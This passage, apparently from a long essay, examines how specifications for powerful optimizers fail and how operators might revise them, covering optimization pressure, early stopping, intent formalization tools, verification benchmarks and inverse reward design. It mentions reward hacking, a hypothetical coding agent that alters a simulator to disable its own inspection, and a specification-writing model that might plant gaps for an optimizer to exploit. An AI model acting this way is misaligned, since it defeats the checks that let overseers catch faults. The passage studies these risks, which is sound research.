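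Weak selection can still mislead, because a repair usually fixes only the fault that someone saw. Suppose that half of all first specifications are sound, and each of the others has one gap that inspection can reveal and one that it cannot. Inspection catches the visible gap nine times in ten. A design that passes at the first attempt has a 91% chance of coming from a sound specification. If the design fails and the operator repairs the visible gap, the next design may pass the same inspection, but the hidden gap is certainly still there. The figures are invented, but they show why a pass after five repairs is weaker evidence of a sound specification than a pass with none.

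Later rounds of revision may also add little. Returns diminished in the reward-design experiments, probably because, according to the paper, most of the reward functions are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Adjusting the weights cannot add a missing term. Booth and colleagues found that designers fit hand-tuned reward functions to whichever learning algorithm they are using, so an operator who moves to a stronger system may find that earlier fixes no longer work.

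Marklund and colleagues object that designers can patch any one failure but cannot list them all in advance. By itself, this is an argument against relying on foresight. An operator who revises the specification doesn't need a complete list, but does need each failure the system finds to be visible and to do little damage. The imaginary coding agent that runs an energy grid meets neither condition. Altering the simulator disables the inspection that should have caught the loosened safety thresholds, so the operator may not notice the failure until there is a blackout.

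Inspection can miss slow faults even when nothing interferes with it. If the operator builds ten of the rusting vessels with 6 mm walls and runs them for five years, there is only about a 3% chance that any of them yields, but half will have yielded after twenty years. A five-year pass-or-fail trial would therefore very likely approve the design. Measuring the walls after one year would show the loss, but only an operator who already suspects that the walls get thinner would measure them.

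### Searching less hard

The operator can limit how widely the system searches so that it doesn't find the gaps in the specification, instead of repairing every one. Marklund and colleagues proved that a safe objective may need an impractical amount of information if the system is capable enough. They also proved that even an objective with very little information about the operator's wishes can improve on the starting point if the system's capabilities are limited by the right amount, a result they call Goldilocks' Law.

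Their limited system begins with the best strategies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the operator's wishes. It then moves towards strategies that score well, but pays a price for moving away from that starting mixture. A number λ sets the optimization pressure, and the result has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(λ × score)

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and as λ grows the system puts nearly all its probability on whatever scores highest. Suppose one draft design in ten is good, with a score and a true value of 1. One in a million is a trick that scores 3 but has a true value of −10, and the rest have a score and a true value of 0.

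| Pressure λ | Average score | Share of tricks | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 in a million | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.02% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.3% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 2.5% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 17% | −0.94 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 99.98% | −10.00 |

The best pressure is about 3.4, which gives an average true value of 0.70. If tricks made up one draft in a thousand, the best pressure would be about 0.55 and the average true value only 0.11. An operator who has never thought of the trick cannot know how common it is, so they cannot work out the best pressure.

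The theorem states that for any amount of information, however small, some objective and some positive λ do better than the starting point, provided that the starting strategies are not all equally good. The proof builds such an objective by shrinking the true one and adding independent random noise, then shows that true value rises as λ first increases from zero. It gives no way to find the best λ or to predict the size of the gain, which may be tiny. The error in this objective is also convenient because random noise does not consistently favour bad designs, whereas an operator who forgets about rust makes a systematic error that favours thin walls.

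*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a method for deciding when to stop optimizing. It treats objectives as directions and measures the difference between the written objective and the true one as the angle between them. Given an upper limit on that angle, the method stops before value could fall under any possible true objective within the limit. This caution can sacrifice value, because optimizing further would usually lower only one of those objectives and raise most of the others. An operator who may have forgotten something also has no obvious way to set the limit.

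Stopping when the score levels off is a cruder method, but it doesn't require measuring true value. *Critical-State RL* (2026) includes a toy example in which the score climbs towards 1 while a hidden cost grows steadily. True value peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. Someone with noisy measurements of true value would stop at step 9 on average and get 0.560. Someone who sees only the score and stops when it levels off would stop at step 19 and still get 0.547. But the hidden cost in this example is mild, and if it were three times as high, true value would peak at step 2.

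As a search continues, true value can rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other patterns that researchers have described, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. If a score is too high by the same amount for every design, it ranks the designs correctly and more search does no harm. The danger depends on whether the score's errors favour the designs that a harder search would find, so a successful short trial is weak evidence of what a longer search would do.

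Restraint also limits what a system can achieve. In the table, even the best pressure gives an average of 0.70, while a system that always picked a good design would get 1. Marklund and colleagues point out that the great promise of superintelligent systems is that they could do things people don't know how to do, and a system that must stay close to familiar strategies is less likely to find these. The loss is small for a pressure vessel because ordinary vessels are already good, but a material that nobody has made before may have no familiar design to stay close to.

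### A procedure for revising a specification

Within these limits, an operator can still learn more from each failure by changing how they revise. Before the first run, they should choose a reference design, such as a vessel that has been in service for decades, and reserve some checks for the end. If the final design fails one of these checks, the operator can repair the specification, but that check no longer counts as independent evidence because the specification has been revised to pass it.

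The trials should then progress from ones where mistakes do little harm to ones where they do more. For the transit system, the operator would start with invented cities, move on to unusual ones, then run the real city's data and treat the result as a proposal to study. The city could then run buses along one proposed route for a year before digging anything. The operator should increase the strength of the search separately from the stakes, because if both change at once it is hard to tell which caused a new fault. The operator should also inspect any sudden jump in the score, even if nothing looks wrong.

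When a fault appears, the operator has to decide how much to change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method that automates this step. The method compares runs of the newly trained system with runs of a reference system, collects judgments of which is better, and learns a correction to the original reward. It leaves the reward alone where it already agrees with the judgments. Where they disagree, it prefers lowering the score of the worse run to raising the score of the better one, on the theory that most reward hacking comes from scoring some bad behaviour too highly. On a set of benchmarks, the method needed far fewer judgments than learning a reward from scratch. However, the experiments used a computer to generate the judgments from the true objective, so they did not test whether people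 would notice the faults.

A correction learned from people's judgments is a small human model, so an operator who wants to avoid modeling people has to write corrections by hand. They can still follow the same two rules. They should also record what each fault suggests about the rest of the specification, as in this record for the vessel.

| Fault found | Narrow repair | What else may be missing |
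|---|---|---|
| The wall is about to stretch at working pressure | Require a safety factor of 3 | Margins for overfilling and faulty gauges |
| There is no ring around the opening | Require a ring | Welds, supports and end caps, since the formula covers only a plain tube |
| The chosen steel turns brittle in frost | Exclude that steel | Heat, damp and rust, since the environment model has no weather |

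The last column is where an operator might think of rust before a vessel bursts. The narrow repair for frost would never lead there.

The record also helps the operator decide when to stop. They can keep the specification fixed, run the system on many varied inputs and sort the faults into kinds. They can then estimate the chance that the next run will show a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs, a method statisticians use for species that a survey has missed. If six kinds each occurred once in 40 runs, the chance is about 15%. The estimate covers only faults that inspection can detect, and the operator has to start the count again after every repair, because the system will then produce different designs.

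The operator should set a limit for the estimate before the first run, when there is no finished design to defend. If the estimate falls below the limit and the design passes the reserved checks, the design can go on to the next stage. If new kinds of fault keep appearing at the same rate after several rounds of repair, or if a serious fault could show up only in use, the operator should give the system a smaller task.

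## Using language models and other tools to write specifications

An operator can write a specification alone, use tools that contain no human model, or have a language model draft it and then check the draft. People working alone make many mistakes, as the experiments with reward functions and temporal logic showed. Language models can turn a plain request into a formal one, which is the hardest part of the job, because of what they have learned from human writing. But that learning also leads them to model people, so Kumar and Garrabrant would rule them out.

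### Tools without human models

An operator can start from a library of specifications that other people have already written. Engineering codes for pressure vessels, for example, generally require the designer to allow for corrosion, so an operator who copies their rules is protected from rust without having thought of it. Such a code contains a great deal of human judgment, but it is fixed text, and nothing in it would help a system predict what its operator will overlook. However, one faulty definition in a library makes every statement that uses it wrong, and a library covers only the kinds of thing that people have built before.

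A domain-specific language is a small formal language for one kind of problem. Lahiri describes one called 3D, for the formats of binary messages. The operator writes down the layout of a message in 3D, and a program called EverParse turns this description into a parser, which is software that reads such messages. The parser is provably correct and cannot read or write memory that it shouldn't. The operator never has to mention memory, because the tool's designers have handled that requirement for every user.

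Automatic provers can also check whether a specification is contradictory or empty. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran both checks on contracts for programs in Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. The first check tries to prove that no input meets the contract's precondition, which says what inputs the program must handle. The second tries to prove that every output meets the contract's postcondition.

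Many faulty contracts pass both checks. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a program that returns the shortest list in a collection. Its contract requires the result to be as short as the shortest list, but doesn't require it to come from the collection. If the collection holds [1, 2] and [3], the contract accepts [9]. The contract is neither contradictory nor empty, and a prover can't detect that a requirement is missing.

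### Intent formalization

Lahiri calls the whole job intent formalization, which he defines as automatically translating what a user informally wants into formal specifications that a machine can check. He describes four levels, which the table applies to the request to remove every number that occurs more than once in a list.

| Level | Example | How a machine uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] must give [1, 3, 4] | Runs the program on that input |
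| Code contract | Every number in the result occurs once in the input | Checks each result as the program runs |
| Logical contract | The same condition, stated for all possible lists | Proves it without running the program |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a special notation | Generates a correct program from it |

Users can start at the top of the table, with the specifications that take the least effort, and move down as they need more reliability. Lahiri suggests beginning with tests on inputs where different readings of the request would give different outputs. He distinguishes this from autoformalization, which translates a complete text into logic. A user's request is usually incomplete, so a faithful translation of it would be incomplete too.

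### Asking about cases where programs disagree

TiCoder, described in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), uses this idea. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that most evenly divides the programs that pass from those that fail. A test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. If two programs pass and three fail, the score is 0.67. If all five pass, it is 0, because the user's answer would not eliminate any programs.

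In one TiCoder example, the user wants a function that recognizes two lowercase words joined by an underscore. TiCoder shows the user "aa_bb_cc", and the user answers that it should not count. TiCoder then discards every program that accepts it.

TiCoder models people only through its candidate programs, which are guesses about what people usually mean by such a request. Choosing the question only requires counting, so an operator could use the same method with candidates from another source, such as specifications written separately by two engineers for the same vessel. For some restricted formal languages, a constraint solver can find an input on which two programs differ.

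Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on 15 people. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but most were PhD students. Each person did three short tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. In every task, they had to pick the one correct program out of five. They were right 40% of the time without TiCoder's questions, 84% when they answered yes or no to two tests, and 64% when they had to supply the correct output themselves. The improvement from 40% to 64% could be due to chance. Each figure is based on about 15 answers, so the size of TiCoder's benefit is uncertain.

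People also gave wrong answers to the questions. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone shown 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. A mistake like this eliminates every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question. They warn that people might sometimes have missed the error if the language model had proposed 3.

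In a larger test, software simulated a user who never makes mistakes. On one set of Python problems, a single suggestion from GPT-4 was correct 67% of the time, rising to 82% after the simulated user answered one question. Real users would gain less because they make mistakes.

### Conditions that catch bugs

Language models can also write conditions that a program's output must meet. Lahiri reports that such conditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects. The figure comes from *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), in which the conditions caught 64 of 525 bugs. This total covers two language models and two ways of prompting them, with ten attempts per function for each combination. The best single combination, GPT-4 with the faulty code included in the prompt, caught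 47 bugs, or 9%.

One of the bugs was in a function that wraps text. Its documentation gave a maximum line width, but the function sometimes produced longer lines. GPT-4 read the documentation and wrote a condition that no line may be longer than the maximum width.

Endres and colleagues counted a bug as caught if the condition failed on the faulty program and held on the repaired one. Someone looking for an unknown bug has only the faulty program, so they can't easily tell whether a failure means the program is wrong or the condition is. In GPT-4's best setup, 73% of single attempts produced a condition that ran, and 39% produced one that held on the repaired program. So, judging by the tests, nearly half of the conditions that ran were wrong.

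Comparing the language model with Daikon, an older tool with no human model, shows what the language model adds. Daikon runs a program many times and reports conditions that held on every run. One buggy function could pick a negative starting value for a statistical calculation. GPT-4 wrote that the result must be at least zero. Daikon reported that the result was always about 1.00002 or 1.5, which was true of the test runs but not of the function in general. Daikon's condition still exposed the bug, and Daikon caught at least one bug that the language models missed. But Daikon can only describe what an existing program does, so it cannot help an operator who asks for something new.

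### Benchmarks of whole specifications

One good condition is enough to catch a bug, but a system that does not model people needs a specification with no important gaps. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write complete specifications for 581 programming competition problems, defining the valid inputs and correct outputs for each. The test cases included "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. A specification passed only if it classified every test case correctly.

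Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models succeeded on between 21.5% and 25.5%. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every valid example on 77% of the problems, but on almost a fifth of all problems they also accepted something invalid. Agarwal and colleagues call such a specification unsound, while Lahiri would call it incomplete. It looks right to anyone who tests it only on valid answers, and a strong search could exploit it. When Agarwal and colleagues showed the model 191 of its own faulty specifications, it wrongly approved 49.

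Wang and colleagues had language models write contracts for the programs in 762 tasks, along with proofs that the programs meet them. A verifier accepts a file if the program meets the contract, and a loose contract is easier to meet. Of the accepted files, only 42.3% passed three further checks for empty contracts, wrong behaviour on test cases and differences from a reference contract. The true share of good contracts may be higher, because the last check flags any contract that the prover fails to show is equivalent to the reference, even if it is.

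Some of the reference contracts were wrong as well. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 that looked suspicious, and reviewers judged 36 of them probably defective. In one case, 11 files had failed against a reference that lacked a guarantee, and 10 of them became equivalent to it once the guarantee was restored. An operator who compares a draft with an existing library therefore has to consider that the library may be at fault.

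### Treating the written objective as a clue

Other methods assume that the operator's specification is incomplete and look for evidence of what is missing. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written objective as evidence about the true one. In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. She doesn't think of lava, which the robot later encounters.

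The robot assumes that Alice chose her function because it produced good behaviour in the world she had in mind. The model is:

probability of writing this function ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in that world)

β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. Her training world contained no lava, so the robot's behaviour there would have been worth the same to her whether she hated lava or loved it. What her reward function implies about lava is therefore no evidence of whether she wants the robot to avoid it.

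The robot then has to plan without knowing the value of lava. Suppose it loses 1 point for each square it crosses, the direct route has four squares of dirt and two of lava, and a detour has ten squares of dirt. Alice's true score for each lava square, in addition to the lost point, might be −20, 0 or 20. The table gives the score of each route.

| Way of planning | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
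| Take Alice's function literally, with lava at 0 | −6 | −10 |
| Average over the three possibilities | −6 | −10 |
| Assume the worst of the three | −46 | −10 |

Only the robot that assumes the worst takes the detour. Uncertainty alone does not protect it, because the average of the possible values can look as harmless as the literal one. But assuming the worst also makes the robot avoid a pot of gold that Alice forgot to mention, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it use its uncertainty to decide what to ask her.

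In simulations, the method greatly reduced the number of runs in which the robot entered lava, even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. The method did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the robot then had to infer an objective defined on the raw readings from behaviour planned using the classifier's labels.

This brings back a crude human model. The robot needs a theory of how Alice chooses reward functions, an estimate of her competence and a record of the world she was imagining. The theory also assumes that her errors are random, but real designers make systematic ones, like the experts who rated each state and forgot how the points would add up. An operator could avoid the human model by writing a constraint that forbids any terrain, material or temperature missing from the test cases. The robot would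 still detour around the lava, but the constraint would not reproduce a subtler result. In that case, two sensors had always agreed during design, and the robot, unsure which one Alice's function relied on, went to the target that both sensors recognized.

### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

People also leave evidence of their preferences in the places where they live and work. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) describe an example in which Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and a vase is in the way. Alice doesn't mention the vase, but it is still intact even though she has been walking around the room.

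Their algorithm considers many possible reward functions for Alice, simulates how she would have behaved under each one and finds which of them make the present state likely. Suppose there are three equally good routes across the room and one goes through the vase. If Alice didn't care about the vase, its chance of surviving five crossings would be (2/3)^5, or 13%. If she did care, it would almost certainly survive. An intact vase is therefore more than seven times as likely if she cares.

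The algorithm can distinguish side effects that people want from those they don't, which general penalties on change cannot do. In one test, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running, but the robot's written objective was only to reach a door. Robots given either of two impact penalties let the train stop, because the penalties counted using up a battery as a side effect. The algorithm inferred from the running train and a used battery that someone wanted the train kept running, so its robot replaced the battery when necessary.

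The method failed when the vase was somewhere Alice would never have walked. The vase would have survived there whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that she did, and the robot broke it. For the same reason, a robot can learn little from the state of the world about conditions that people haven't faced, such as those created by a new material. The experiments also used tiny worlds whose rules the robot knew and whose relevant features the researchers had listed by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later replaced the known rules and hand-listed features with learned models, and a simulated robot reproduced a skill from a single state.

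The human model here is the simulated Alice, who usually acts in her own interest but sometimes makes mistakes. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes its human model explicit by treating the state of the world as something people have chosen. A robot can treat a pristine carpet as evidence that people avoid walking on it only if the robot assumes they could have walked there and decided not to.

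### One system writes and another optimizes

A language model, or a program that simulates Alice, could do the inference and write the specification. A separate system that does not model people, the optimizer, could then receive only the formal text. This still breaks Kumar and Garrabrant's rule about who may write specifications, so the question is which of their reasons for leaving people out would still hold.

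Software engineers already use something like this arrangement. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which language models translate published standards for network messages into descriptions in the 3D language, and EverParse generates parsers from them. 3DGen has produced verified parsers for 20 formats. But EverParse does not search for unexpected ways to satisfy a description, so its success is little evidence of how a powerful optimizer would behave.

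The best argument for separating the writer from the optimizer is that the optimizer, which searches most widely and may find things nobody understands, would have no information about its overseers. Kumar and Garrabrant's arguments about manipulation and about judging designs would therefore still apply to it. They also suspect that systems that model people are slightly more likely to contain parts that act like agents, and the optimizer would avoid this added risk. The writer needs no access to the world, and people and automatic provers can inspect the short text it produces before anyone runs the optimizer.

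But the optimizer will stay ignorant of people only if its environment contains none. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports evidence that agents trained among real or simulated people learn human preferences, while agents trained without people do not. An optimizer working on the steel vessel would meet this condition, but one working on the transit system would interact with simulated passengers.

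The specification can also carry information about people. Variable names and comments are the easiest to remove, and removing them may not hurt performance much. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had language models write verified programs from formal specifications, and found that adding a description in ordinary language did not significantly improve the results. But those models had learned from human text, so they may have recognized the tasks anyway. The numbers cannot be removed, and an objective that weighs thousands of concerns describes people in some detail. If a bug reversed its sign, the optimizer would pursue what people most want to avoid. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about bugs therefore becomes weaker as the specification becomes more detailed.

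The separation also makes the writer's mistakes more harmful. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. A model that does both jobs would usually produce the right program despite the gap in its specification, because it has learned what such problems normally require. A separate optimizer has only the specification. The contract for the shortest list, for example, gives it no basis for choosing [3] over [9].

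The risk of manipulation could also move to the writer. If developers train the writer on which drafts operators approve, it will learn what gets approved. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the same problem with designs to studying past exam papers. The operator could still inspect the design independently, but not the specification, and people who read formal rules often accept flawed ones. A writer with goals of its own could also leave a gap that it expected the operator to miss and the optimizer to find.

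This would be difficult because the writer would have to predict both of them, and a weak language model probably couldn't. But the weakest models in Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark got about three-quarters of their specifications wrong, so an operator who chooses a weak writer for safety gets more accidental gaps.

I think language models are worth using for tasks like the vessel, where the specification is short and the optimizer's world contains no people, as long as they don't write the final text. The operator could ask a language model what goes wrong with steel gas vessels over thirty years. Rust would very likely be on the list, although none of the automatic checks could have found it. The operator can look up whether steel rusts, which leaves little room for manipulation. The operator, or an engineering code, would then supply the constraint. Several language models could also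 draft specifications separately, and a solver could look for a vessel that one draft accepts and another rejects, much as TiCoder looks for tests that distinguish between programs. Agreement between the drafts would be weaker evidence than disagreement, since models trained on much the same text are likely to leave out the same things.

Advice about values is harder to check. If a language model suggests a safety factor of 3 beside a school, or a weight for each district of a city, it is making a judgment the operator was supposed to make, and the operator can't check that judgment against a handbook.
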